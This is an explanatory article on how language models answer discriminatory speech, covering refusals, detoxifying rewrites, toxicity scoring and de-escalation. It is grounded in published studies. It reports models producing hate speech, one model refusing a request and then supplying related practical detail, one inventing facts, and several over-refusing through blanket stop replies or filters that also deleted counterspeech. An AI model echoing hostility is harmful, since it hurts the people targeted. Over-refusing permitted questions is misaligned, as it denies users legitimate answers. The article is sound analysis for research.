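# Neutralising replies to discriminatory speech in language models: de-escalation, context and the cost to helpfulness

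## What is a neutralising reply to discriminatory speech?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of the messages they receive express contempt for a group of people or ask for a text that attacks one. A model may do as the user asks, decline, or give a neutralising reply. A neutralising reply uses de-escalation, context or another framing to weaken the hostility, without repeating or assisting the discrimination. This is a descriptive name that no research field has adopted as a technical term, and the relevant knowledge comes from neighbouring work on answering hate speech online, rewriting abusive text and training chatbots to be safe.

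### Basic terms

Discriminatory speech is language that attacks or demeans people, or calls for worse treatment of them, because of a group they belong to. The United Nations' 2019 definition of hate speech, quoted in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024), is similar. It covers any speech, writing or behaviour that attacks people or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another part of their identity. Neither definition requires a slur. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of commercial moderation software, emphasises effects and treats hate speech as an act of discrimination that works to deny its targets equal opportunities and rights. On that view, a polite notice that denies a family a flat because of their ethnicity is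 hate speech.

Toxicity is the rudeness or hatefulness of a text, which researchers usually measure with an automatic classifier that gives a score from 0 to 1. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, run by the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The definition mentions no group, so a text can be toxic without being discriminatory. Discriminatory texts that are not toxic cause most of the difficulty in measuring neutralising replies.

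A refusal is a reply that declines the request, with or without a reason. Counterspeech is a direct, non-hateful response that challenges hateful speech; Bär and colleagues add that people usually post it publicly and that it is meant to make the hateful writer reconsider. Neutralising replies overlap with counterspeech but include a wider range of responses. They may lower the user's anger or fear without agreeing with the hostile claim (de-escalation). They may supply facts, history or circumstances that the claim leaves out (counter-context), or present the group through several cultural viewpoints, including those of its own members (multicultural framing). They may also help with any reasonable need behind the message. A reply that does these things is still not neutral between a prejudice and the people it targets.

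A language model writes all of these replies in the same way. It calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Numbers inside the model, called weights, determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the weights, which makes some continuations more likely and others less likely. A typical refusal opens with an apology because the model learned that continuation in training, and developers can train it to produce a different one. An instruction in the prompt changes only the text that the model continues, not the weights.

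### Four situations

The right reply depends on what the user is doing. A user may state a prejudice, for instance that members of some religion cannot be trusted. The user has not asked the model to write anything and is the only audience, so the model has little to refuse. The important choice is whether the model agrees, objects or asks a question.

When a user asks for discriminatory text, such as a leaflet, a joke or a post, the output can reach people outside the conversation, including those it targets. A gentle tone towards the user does not help those people if the model also writes the text.

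Sincere questions about a group can look very similar to hostile ones. Someone who asks whether immigrants commit more crime than other residents may be hostile, or may have heard the claim from a colleague and want to know whether it is true. The question has an answer, and a model that declines to give it is over-refusing, which means refusing a harmless request. It also leaves a sincere asker with only the colleague's claim.

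Finally, an operator may use a model to answer a stranger's post on social media. Bär and colleagues did this in a field experiment on Twitter/X with 2,664 users who had posted hateful content. For part of the sample, Llama 3 wrote replies tailored to the users' posts, and the researchers published them, sending each user at most one. The recipients had not asked for a reply, and other people could read the exchange. A chatbot user has chosen to talk to the model and can argue back, so evidence from one setting may not apply to the other.

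### An example: the landlord post

Suppose a user writes, "Our town was safe until the immigrants came. Write a post telling landlords not to rent to them." The message both states a prejudice and asks for discriminatory text. A reply can treat several parts of the message separately.

The message expresses fear, since the writer feels less safe than before. It also contains a checkable claim, that the town was safe until immigrants arrived. Local crime figures could contradict or support that timing, although even a matching date would not establish who committed the offences. By writing "the immigrants", the writer generalises about a group, holding all of its members responsible for whatever any of them did. The second sentence requests discriminatory text. If landlords followed the advice, families would lose the chance of a home because of where they came from. The writer may also have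 a legitimate need, such as getting the council to deal with break-ins. The model cannot know whether this need exists, but it can ask.

| Reply | What the user would receive |
|---|---|
| Compliance | A post urging landlords to turn immigrants away, perhaps with an invented crime story to strengthen it. |
| Bare refusal | One sentence declining to write the post. |
| Polite rewriting | A courteous post asking landlords to "give preference to established local families" for the sake of the neighbourhood. |
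| Change of subject | Some friendly remarks about small-town life, which touch neither the fear nor the request. |
| Neutralising reply | An acknowledgement that feeling unsafe at home is hard, and a plain statement that the model will not help shut people out of housing because of their origin. It then asks what has happened, points to the local crime figures and offers to draft a post about the safety problem itself. |

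The neutralising reply includes a refusal, but only of the part that would do the harm. It is the longest of the five and the easiest to get wrong, because too much sympathy may sound like agreement and too much correction turns into a lecture. Of the other four, polite rewriting is the hardest to tell apart from a neutralising reply, because the result looks civil and a large body of research treats producing such text as a success.

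### Rewriting and replying

In detoxification research, a program rewrites a toxic text as a non-toxic version that keeps the meaning. The result is still the original writer's message, whereas a neutralising reply is addressed to the writer and may contradict everything they said.

Chat models sometimes reply to a toxic post when told to rewrite it. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, built a rewriting system called DetoxLLM and compared it with general chat models. One test post insulted a woman, argued that all races had suffered slavery at some point and told readers to stop using the subject as a political card. The chat version of Meta's LLaMA-2, told to rewrite the post, instead lectured its writer, advising them to "consider the impact of your words". DetoxLLM, which the researchers had fine-tuned from the same LLaMA-2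 family, removed the insult and kept the argument. The lecture is a reply of sorts, though a poor one, since it addresses the writer's manners and ignores the argument about slavery. Khondaker and colleagues found that the chat models did this especially often when the toxic text was a question or part of a conversation, answering it as if it were addressed to them.

A rewrite is enough only when the discrimination is in a post's wording rather than its underlying claim. Another post in the same test set complained that the country had no say over people who enter on an EU passport, and called them a dehumanising name. DetoxLLM removed the insult and kept the complaint, leaving a claim about migration policy that readers may dispute but that demeans nobody.

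Other texts cannot be rewritten to remove the toxicity without changing the meaning. Khondaker and colleagues call these non-detoxifiable. One message in their training data wishes its reader illness and death, and the non-toxic version hopes that the reader recovers and finds peace. DetoxLLM handles such cases with a second model that compares the two texts and warns the user if the meaning has changed. This second model was correct on 83 per cent of test pairs.

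Hate speech proper is harder to neutralise. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 11,905 hateful posts and to check each result for lost meaning and remaining toxicity. The model at first produced no rewrite for 4,103 posts, mostly because it refused. A more elaborate prompt recovered 474, and the finished dataset, ParaDeHate, has 8,276 pairs. An automatic classifier rated 98 per cent of the rewrites as non-toxic, while their similarity in meaning to the originals averaged 0.74, where an exact copy scores 1. Some rewrites lose more meaning than that average suggests. One turned a post that directed racial and sexual abuse at a US congresswoman into a report that Donald Trump had left out some "additional negative descriptors".

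Another approach abandons the original claim. In *Alternative Speech*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) propose replacing a hateful sentence with a corrected one, and compare this with counter-narrative, a factual rebuttal addressed to the speaker. They ask annotators to keep the speaker's intent where possible, but several of their examples reverse it. For example, a complaint that Muslims demand too much becomes a statement that Muslims make no unreasonable demands. The same method would turn the landlord post into an appeal to welcome immigrant tenants, which this user would be unlikely to publish. Nine raters scored 18 examples from 1 to 5 for how far they might improve the speaker's attitude. They gave the rebuttals 2.69, the corrected sentences 2.85 and both together 3.65. The sample is tiny and the raters were guessing at other people's reactions, but the result gives some support to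 replies that object to the claim and also offer the user something else to write.

### Polite discrimination and the toxicity score

The courteous post about "established local families" contains no insult and does not mention immigrants. But a landlord who acts on it will turn away the same applicants as one who acts on a crude version, and its respectable tone may win over readers whom abuse would have put off. Rewriting has therefore not neutralised the post, because the harm lies in what it encourages readers to do. Civil language still has value of its own, and an insult hurts regardless of the argument around it, so the rewrite of the EU passport post does count as an improvement.

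Researchers have several names for discrimination of this kind. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxicity detection in French, lists "deceptive benevolence", in which a hateful claim is phrased in a polite, rational or kindly way. *MDIT-Bench* (2025), a test for models that handle both images and text, notes that implicit toxicity can contain no offensive words and may even be positive in sentiment. The audit by Hartmann and colleagues cites a sentence, written like a scientific finding, that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a race.

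Toxicity classifiers handle such text badly. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, and all five let too much implicit hate speech through. In the ParaDeHate experiments, Yuan and colleagues gave a classifier the hateful posts unchanged as a baseline, and it passed 31 per cent of them as non-toxic. Some of those posts were probably never hateful (one published example only complains about people who agree with everything), so the figure overstates the classifier's errors. The next baseline is stronger evidence. Deleting only the toxic words raised the pass rate to 65 per cent, although the texts kept nearly all of their measured meaning.

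Individual toxicity scores also depend on vocabulary. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of 110 million messages from the social network Parler, measures hate speech and toxicity separately and gives sample toxicity scores. A crude insult to one named person scored 0.84, "Catch them and throw them all in prison" scored 0.51, and a call to boycott Amazon scored 0.10. The insult scored highest of the three, although it attacks no group. Whether the prison message is discriminatory depends on who "them" refers to, which is unclear from the sentence alone. The polite landlord post is much like the boycott call in form, since both ask readers to stop dealing with someone, and it could well score as low.

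Toxicity scores from Jigsaw's Perspective API need careful interpretation. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool. They point out that its score measures neither the severity of a text nor the share of people who would object to it, and that the tool ignores who is speaking to whom. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49 per cent. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the end of the service, after which nobody will be able to repeat the older measurements.

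Toxicity scores can overrate refusals and underrate good neutralising replies. A refusal scores very well because it contains no rude words. In tests by Khondaker and colleagues, LLaMA-2's chat model produced "non-toxic" output 98 per cent of the time, largely by declining or lecturing, but its word overlap with the expected rewrites was 11 on a 100-point scale, against 59 for DetoxLLM. A good reply to the landlord message has to name immigrants and may have to restate the accusation to answer it. The audited moderation services often treated a group's name as a sign of hate, and they flagged counterspeech too readily. A developer who selected replies by toxicity score alone could therefore choose the bare refusal, or the courteous post to landlords, over the answer that addresses the user's fear.

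## How do language models answer discriminatory speech now?

Current commercial models seldom help with clearly harmful requests in their developers' own tests. It is harder to tell what they write instead, because these tests count a one-line refusal and a thoughtful answer as equal successes. Studies that sorted replies by type used models from 2023 and 2024. They show what kinds of reply are possible and how instructions change them, but not how often a 2026 chatbot gives each kind.

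### Tests of current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports the model's harmless response rate, which is the share of clearly harmful prompts for which the reply did not help with the requested harm. The prompts covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. The rate was 94.67 per cent through the API, the interface other companies use to build products, with no system prompt (instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation). It was 99.53 per cent on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, where the system prompt includes safety guidance. Both rates combine subjects as different as illegal drugs, eating disorders and targeted violence, so neither is a rate for discriminatory speech.

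In some of the failures, the model refused the explicit request and then supplied related practical detail. For instance, it declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make the injection safer. A reply in the landlord example could fail in the same way, by declining to write the post and then listing respectable-sounding reasons for rejecting a tenant. Anthropic's policy experts also reviewed longer conversations about violent extremism. They found that Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when a user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

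OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the share of replies that the company's safety policies allow as its main measure. OpenAI chose difficult conversations from real use for this test because its models had nearly reached full marks on older ones. Astra did at least as well as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. On a separate set of forbidden requests that combined text and images, its score for hate fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Tabbit's summary of the card for the GPT-5.6 models gives a hate score of 0.999 on that test, which leaves little room for improvement. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats", which is more relevant to how a good reply sounds.

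A bare refusal of the landlord post and the full neutralising reply would both pass the two companies' measures. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, set a more demanding test of how well models detect and counter hostile content. For the index announced in ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), human and AI evaluators assessed more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics. Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* lists the overall scores as 80 for Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini, 31 for Llama and 21 for Grok.

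The gaps between models are much wider here than in the developers' figures, probably in part because a model can avoid helping with hatred and still fail to answer it. Recognising prejudice is also easier than responding to it. According to Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism*, Grok detected bias at high rates when asked survey-style questions but came last overall. The chats date from August to October 2025 and the Claude model was Sonnet 4, so the ranking may no longer hold. The ranking also depends on ADL's definitions. Jewish Insider (2026) describes one of the three categories as antisemitism that targets Zionists or Zionism, and people disagree about where criticism of Zionism becomes antisemitic.

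### When a better answer scores worse

Another ADL test, *The Safety Divide*, counted keywords, so it could penalise good neutralising replies much as toxicity scores do. Researchers sent ten prompts, ten times each, to 17 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and added OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 for comparison. Some prompts asked for Holocaust denial or invited an antisemitic stereotype, and others concerned explosives, untraceable guns, or the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops. A request for Holocaust denial produced content that ADL counted as harmful in 14 per cent of runs.

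The researchers' "guardrail score" is a weighted average of how often a model refused, how often it avoided evasive phrases such as "for educational purposes only", and how often its reply was free of harmful content. A program checked for each by matching words. Its hate speech keywords included "racist", "sexist" and "discriminate", so a model that answered a stereotype by calling it racist could lose marks for harmful content and lose more for not refusing.

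GPT-5 scored 0.75 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.94. GPT-5 refused less often (69 per cent against 82 per cent), and the program detected harmful content in 26 per cent of its replies and in none of GPT-4o's. ADL suggests that the newer replies may not be worse. OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give safe completions, which help as much as its safety policy allows, instead of choosing only between compliance and refusal. On one prompt, GPT-4o began with a warning that the topic was sensitive, while GPT-5 usually left the warning out and addressed the antisemitic tropes in the answer itself.

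OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b made the opposite error, refusing nearly everything and scoring 0.99. ADL left it out of most of the results, reasoning that a safe model also engages with users and redirects them. The same reasoning weakens one of ADL's more alarming findings, that no open model refused a prompt about an antisemitic conspiracy theory, because a model that explained why the theory is false would also count as not refusing. ADL checked some replies by hand and acknowledges that the scoring may have misclassified others, so the study is better evidence about individual replies than about which model is safest.

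### Why a model may echo hostility

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. If hostile posts usually continue in the same voice, or draw agreement from other users, then a hostile continuation is a good prediction, and nothing in the task rewards disagreement. After "Our town was safe until the immigrants came", a likely next sentence is "Now nobody goes out after dark." A question such as "What has happened?" is also possible, but it belongs to a conversation in which the second speaker does not share the first one's view.

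Developers then train the model to act as an assistant, which makes the question more likely and the complaint less likely. The effect can be weak for input unlike the training examples. A bare statement of prejudice contains no request, so it looks more like the opening of a post than a task. The format of the input also matters, because chat models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's. If a developer leaves those markers out, the prompt contains less evidence that somebody else wrote the hostile sentence.

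### Six kinds of reply

In *Decoding Hate*, Piot and Parapar (2025) tested how seven models respond to hateful messages when given no instructions. The models were LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3, Vicuna, Mistral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They also ran Mistral with its developer's optional "safe prompt", a short instruction to be respectful and avoid prejudiced content. The messages came from two hate speech research datasets. CONAN supplied 4,405 messages, which mostly state a prejudice without slurs. The Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset (DGHS) supplied 22,168, with more slurs, insults and threats.

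An automatic classifier, MetaHate BERT, labelled every reply as hateful or not. On CONAN, it flagged 68.17 per cent of LLaMA 2's replies and 4.88 per cent of GPT-4's. On DGHS, Mistral had the highest rate, at 42.55 per cent, and GPT-4 again had the lowest, at 2.70 per cent. Most models had higher rates on CONAN, the milder collection. Piot and Parapar explain that slurs made the hatred obvious, which led models to avoid the tone, whereas calmer prejudice drew them into continuing the conversation. Vicuna, which its developers fine-tuned from LLaMA 2, showed the opposite pattern. Its rate was 16.71 per cent on CONAN and 36.51 per cent on DGHS, where it tended to reply in the same abusive language.

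The researchers then sampled 100 messages from each collection, choosing only those for which the classifier had flagged at least one model's reply. Two human annotators labelled each of the 1,600 replies without seeing the classifier's output. They agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

They sorted the replies into six types. Counterspeech challenged the message. One model, for example, answered a claim that working women had ruined Western civilisation by calling it an outdated view of women's place in society. Hate speech repeated or extended the hostility. When asked why gay people do not "heal", one model accepted the question and replied that they found their way of life more comfortable. A follow-up continued the conversation without hatred or objection. After a complaint about Muslim men sleeping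 in a church, one model asked why someone had posted the video and what the user thought of it. In a topic shift the model changed the subject, and in a stop it declined or returned an error message.

The sixth type, the informative reply, supplied facts without arguing. One user complained that the British government was giving phones to "migrant invaders". The model produced what looked like a newspaper extract reporting that the Home Office had started doing this. The reply supported the complaint and left the word "invaders" unchallenged, so providing information is not enough to make a reply neutralising.

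The table gives the annotators' results as percentages, with CONAN first and DGHS second.

| Model | Counterspeech | Hate speech | Stop | Follow-up, topic shift or informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 1 / 27 | 80 / 56 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 17 |
| LLaMA 3 | 22 / 15 | 55 / 61 | 0 / 1 | 23 / 23 |
| Vicuna | 84 / 16 | 4 / 58 | 3 / 2 | 9 / 24 |
| Mistral | 14 / 4 | 69 / 68 | 1 / 1 | 16 / 27 |
| Mistral with safe prompt | 24 / 16 | 32 / 41 | 34 / 17 | 10 / 26 |
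| GPT-3.5 | 96 / 67 | 0 / 7 | 2 / 13 | 2 / 13 |
| GPT-4 | 71 / 86 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 27 / 10 |
| Gemini Pro | 10 / 66 | 1 / 1 | 81 / 28 | 8 / 5 |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini were almost equally free of hatred on CONAN, but GPT-3.5 argued back 96 per cent of the time, while Gemini ended 81 per cent of the exchanges. A score that only counted hateful replies would have missed this difference. Some of Gemini's stops may have come from the separate safety filters Google runs around it. GPT-4's 27 per cent in the last column consists entirely of follow-ups, a label that covers both useful questions and remarks that leave the prejudice unchallenged. Annotators also agreed least on follow-ups.

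The percentages for hate speech are high partly because of how Piot and Parapar chose the sample, and they do not estimate how often the models produce hatred in general. LLaMA 2's result is still surprising, because it mostly joined in with the hatred, while a chat model from the same family lectured people about their manners when Khondaker and colleagues asked it to rewrite toxic posts. The contrast may arise because Khondaker and colleagues gave an instruction, while Piot and Parapar sent only the hateful sentence. Several of the published replies read like the next post in a social media thread, which is what a model would write if it treated the message as text to continue.

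### Instructions, fine-tuning and filters

LLaMA 2 and Mistral had produced the most hate speech overall, so Piot and Parapar used them to test three remedies. In the first, they instructed the models to answer hateful messages with counterspeech, defining both terms and asking for empathy and a challenge to the hateful claim. In the second, they told the models to reply to such messages only with "I cannot engage with this conversation." In the third, they fine-tuned the models on messages from a large hate speech dataset, each paired with that sentence as the correct reply. The table shows the percentage of replies that the classifier flagged as hateful.

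| Model and collection | No remedy | Counterspeech instruction | Stop instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, CONAN | 68.17 | 11.13 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 2, DGHS | 34.64 | 3.38 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Mistral, CONAN | 59.30 | 16.40 | 0.60 | 21.04 |
| Mistral, DGHS | 42.55 | 8.15 | 0.67 | 20.05 |

Classifiers easily pass refusals and tend to flag counterspeech, so the comparison is biased towards the stop instruction, which appears to perform clearly better than the alternatives.

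Annotators read 100 of the counterspeech replies for each model and collection. They found no hate speech in LLaMA 2's replies, and labelled all of those to CONAN messages and 95 per cent of those to DGHS as counterspeech. Mistral's replies were 93 per cent counterspeech and 4 per cent hate speech on CONAN, and all counterspeech on DGHS. These figures are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones because the new labels had no category for a refusal or a plain factual reply. But LLaMA 2's rise from 1 to 100 per cent counterspeech on CONAN is too large for the change of labels to explain.

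The wording of the instruction evidently mattered. Mistral's safe prompt asked for respect and fairness in general terms but gave no guidance on answering a hateful message. With that prompt, 32 per cent of the sampled replies on CONAN and 41 per cent on DGHS still contained hate speech. The counterspeech instruction, which described the situation and the desired response, worked much better on the same model. Some of the gain may also have come from format. The published instructions include conversation markers, and if the first experiment lacked them, adding them would have helped regardless of the instruction's wording.

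Counterspeech replies can still contain invented facts, which the annotators labelled "hallucinations". In one message, a user complained about the MOBO Awards, a British prize whose initials stand for "Music of Black Origin", and asked when there would be one for white music. A model replied that the letters stood for "Mobile Original Beatbox Operator". Other replies missed the prejudice, which the annotators labelled "misconception". One answered a remark about women's duty to keep house with general advice that everyone has responsibilities. Both errors were rare, together making up no more than 5 per cent of any of the four samples. But a user who notices that the model got MOBO wrong has good reason to dismiss the rest of its reply.

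Fine-tuning worked on LLaMA 2 but left about a fifth of Mistral's replies flagged. This result does not show that training is weaker than instruction, which other researchers have compared under fairer conditions. The training examples taught only one fixed refusal, so the experiment could not show whether a model can learn to write counterspeech. Piot and Parapar also tested the remedies only on hateful messages, so a model that said "I cannot engage with this conversation" to everyone, including a student asking about the history of racism, would have earned a perfect score.

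They also tried a filter that replaced any reply the classifier flagged with a prepared statement that the system would not engage with hate speech. This cut the share of LLaMA 2's replies in which annotators found hate speech from 80 to 10 per cent on CONAN and from 56 to 22 per cent on DGHS. The filter also removed counterspeech. GPT-3.5 had produced no hate speech in the CONAN sample, but its share of counterspeech fell from 96 to 79 per cent. On DGHS, Gemini lost 27 of its 66 counterspeech replies, although only one of its 100 replies had been hateful. On one of the better models, the filter would mostly have replaced arguments against prejudice with the prepared statement.

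### What the classifier gets wrong

As a filter, the classifier raised false alarms about counterspeech and missed about two in five of LLaMA 2's hateful replies on DGHS. The false alarms also distort the comparison of remedies. In the annotated sample of LLaMA 2's replies under the counterspeech instruction, the classifier flagged 10 per cent on CONAN and 5 per cent on DGHS, but annotators found hate speech in none of them. It also flagged 18 per cent of Mistral's replies on DGHS, where annotators again found no hate speech. Most or all of the 11.13 per cent of LLaMA 2's replies still flagged on CONAN were therefore probably counterspeech. According to the annotations, the counterspeech instruction removed almost as much hate speech as the stop instruction, and the user still got an answer.

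MetaHate BERT was trained on more than 1.2 million messages and had an F1 score of 0.88 in earlier tests, where 1 would mean that it found all the hate speech and raised no false alarms. However, those tests used ordinary posts, not replies that quote a prejudice in order to reject it. Piot and Parapar therefore advise readers to trust the classifier's ranking of the models more than the percentages. The ranking may also be unreliable, because on DGHS the classifier flagged 21.40 per cent of Gemini's replies and 7.92 per cent of GPT-3.5's, while the annotators found hate speech in 1 per cent of Gemini's sample and 7 per cent of GPT-3.5's.

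In their last experiment, Piot and Parapar used LLaMA 2, under human supervision, to rephrase 100 new messages from CONAN in polite language. Two assessors judged that all 100 rewrites were still hateful. The classifier detected 75 per cent of the originals but only 17 per cent of the polite versions.

The drop fits the earlier evidence that classifiers rely on crude wording, but the exact figure depends on accepting the assessors' judgement. One original said that migrants were invading the country and having too many children. Its rewrite said that large numbers of arrivals can strain schools and health services. Like the rewritten EU passport post, this can be read as a claim about policy that demeans nobody. Where the rewriting removed the hatred along with the rudeness, the classifier was right to let the text through.

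Annotators also read the models' uninstructed replies to the polite messages, and found hate speech in 26 per cent of LLaMA 2's, 15 per cent of Mistral's and 4 per cent of GPT-4's. Piot and Parapar conclude that politeness makes hateful replies less likely. This seems right for the models that had mostly echoed the crude messages, such as LLaMA 2, which had produced 80 per cent hate speech in the earlier CONAN sample. But among the models that had mostly objected or stopped, hate speech rose from 0 to 10 per cent for GPT-3.5, from 4 to 10 for Vicuna, from 1 to 6 for Gemini and from 0 to 4 for GPT-4. The two samples contained different messages and the numbers are small, so the rise may be due to chance. It would also be expected if these models had learned to react more to the tone of hateful messages than to their content.

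Both instructions remained useful against polite prejudice. With the counterspeech instruction, LLaMA 2 produced hate speech in 1 per cent of its replies and Mistral in 5 per cent. The stop instruction worked less reliably than before, ending the conversation in 90 per cent of cases for LLaMA 2 and 70 per cent for Mistral. The stop instruction depends on the model recognising the message as hate speech, which is harder when it is polite.

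### Risky questions and controversial ones

Many real users ask awkward questions instead of stating a prejudice. De Keulenaar (2024), in *LLMs and the Generation of "Moderate Speech"*, collected 250 such questions in six languages from 165 Reddit forums. Eight models answered them: two GPT models, three versions of Claude, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The paper separates "risky" questions, which automatic moderation tools score highly for potential harm, from controversial ones, which have a high controversy score on Reddit.

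The models tended to answer risky questions with either a refusal or counterspeech, and their positions varied little. Their answers to controversial questions were less consistent. A model might profess no opinion, try to do justice to all sides, or adopt an academic tone, and some replies were what de Keulenaar calls "emphatic", which may be a slip for "empathic". When a model did take a position, it was not always the same one. A later version of the study, *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech* (de Keulenaar, 2025), put 526 questions to the same eight models and found the same contrast. This confirms the pattern on a larger set of questions but does not show whether it holds for newer systems.

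de Keulenaar's suggested explanation is that developers can define and score risk in advance, whereas a controversy is by nature a matter on which no settled norm exists. This fits the behaviour of the models that Piot and Parapar tested, some of which objected to open abuse and were a little less dependable when the abuse was polite. It also implies that the moderation score partly determines the kind of answer a user can expect. A question about whether immigrants commit more crime could count as risky in one wording and merely controversial in another. The first might bring a refusal or a rebuttal, and the second a survey of opinions that never reaches the crime figures.

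## How does a reply calm an angry user without agreeing?

De-escalation addresses the anger or fear that many hostile messages express, whereas refusals, rebuttals and surveys of opinion respond to what the user has claimed or requested. It has five steps: name the feeling, separate it from the claim about the group, avoid insulting the user, ask about the event behind the anger, and offer something useful to do. They draw on research into conflict, emotional support and the abuse of chatbots, most of which did not involve prejudice.

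### The landlord reply, sentence by sentence

The de-escalating part of a reply to the landlord message might read:

> Feeling unsafe in your own town is hard. I won't write a post asking landlords to turn immigrants away, because families would lose the chance of a home over things they haven't done. Has something happened recently to you or someone you know? If it was a break-in or trouble on the street, I can help you write to the council about it.

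The reply's opening sentence names the user's feeling, which researchers call emotional validation. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026), a study of emotional support in several languages, scores replies on whether they name or mirror the user's feelings, reflect them accurately, avoid judging and convey warmth. Its definition of validation also covers acknowledging a person's thoughts and actions, which is too broad for a reply to a prejudiced user, because the thought may be the prejudice. The opening sentence therefore mentions feeling unsafe and leaves out immigrants. "I understand why the newcomers frighten you" would name the same fear but also accept the user's explanation of it.

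Other researchers also distinguish between validating a user's feelings and endorsing attacks or violence. The system prompt in *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) includes the rule "Validate emotions, not attacks on others." *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a label for replies that validate a user's anger or violent feelings but "not the act".

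The refusal criticises the post and describes what it would do to families without calling the user a racist, which would probably start an argument about the user's character. The prompt by Sun and colleagues goes further and tells the model not to judge who is right. This suits a family quarrel in which the model has heard only one side, but in the landlord case it would leave an accusation against every immigrant in town unanswered.

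It is also a mistake to answer discriminatory speech by objecting only to its tone. In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) tested seven styles of reply to insults on Reddit, including "We appreciate your opinions, but not your aggressive language". They judged this appreciative style the most effective, although the bots overall did not make users less likely to post another insult. If a model gave the same reply to a politely worded discriminatory remark, it would be expressing appreciation for the prejudice.

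The question is about an event, not the user's motives. Asking about motives has worked badly. In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) tested scripted responses to people who said offensive things to a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. Users offended again in 95 per cent of conversations after "Why did you say that?" and in 92 per cent after "I'd rather not talk about that."

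In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users to talk to a chatbot after moderators had removed their toxic comments. At first the chatbot asked why they had written the comment, and 29 per cent of conversations included hostility while 12 per cent included self-reflection. In a second wave, it asked what makes online conversations productive, or about something the user had done online and was not proud of. Hostility fell to 11 per cent and self-reflection rose to 34 per cent. These changes cannot be attributed to the new questions alone, because the researchers also made the chatbot more casual and changed the invitation, which a smaller share of users accepted. Neither wave measurably reduced toxic posting in the following month.

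The last sentence offers a task that addresses the user's problem without harming anyone. The Alexa experiment gives some support for this step. When the chatbot followed "I'd rather not talk about that" with a question about the user's favourite musician, the share of conversations with another offence fell from 92 to 47 per cent. Writing to the council also redirects the user, but it stays with the original concern, and the experiment didn't test such an offer. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, so the effect may differ in size for prejudiced ones. Li and colleagues also warn that moving on without objecting may teach users that abuse goes unnoticed.

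### Feeling first, solution second

A common design choice is to set the order of the steps in a reply. *EmoS* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in spoken language models, includes conversations with angry or panicking users who have an urgent problem. Its instructions require the reply to soothe the user before offering a practical solution.

Sun and colleagues tested a prompt with a similar emphasis. It draws on Nonviolent Communication, a conflict-resolution method that asks people to describe events without judgement and to attend to feelings and needs. Three language models acted as the assistant, and three, including one of the assistant models, played users with low, medium or high resistance to calming down. Each of the nine pairings had 500 five-turn conversations. Another model then scored the change in the user's hostility from -2 (much worse) to +2 (much better).

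The prompt improved the average score in all nine pairings, by between 0.08 and 0.22 points. The most resistant simulated users still ended up more hostile on average than they began. With Llama 3.1 as the assistant, for example, 56 per cent of their conversations escalated, down from 64 per cent without the prompt. In one case, an assistant without the prompt immediately listed practical solutions, and the simulated user threatened "consequences". With the prompt, the assistant first acknowledged the user's frustration, and the user began to negotiate.

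The gains are small, and no human took part as a user or a judge. The disputes were about work, relationships and neighbours, not prejudice. Real people may also react differently to "I hear how frustrated you are", since several participants in the Reddit experiment by Foote and colleagues found the chatbot condescending.

### Emotional and cognitive empathy

Emotional empathy means sharing someone's feeling, and cognitive empathy means understanding their viewpoint. *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) uses an existing scheme that divides empathetic language into three types. An emotional reaction expresses the listener's own feeling, as in "I feel really sad for you". An interpretation states what the other person seems to feel, as in "This must be terrifying". An exploration is a question about something they have not said, such as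 "What happened?" Interpretations and explorations count as cognitive empathy.

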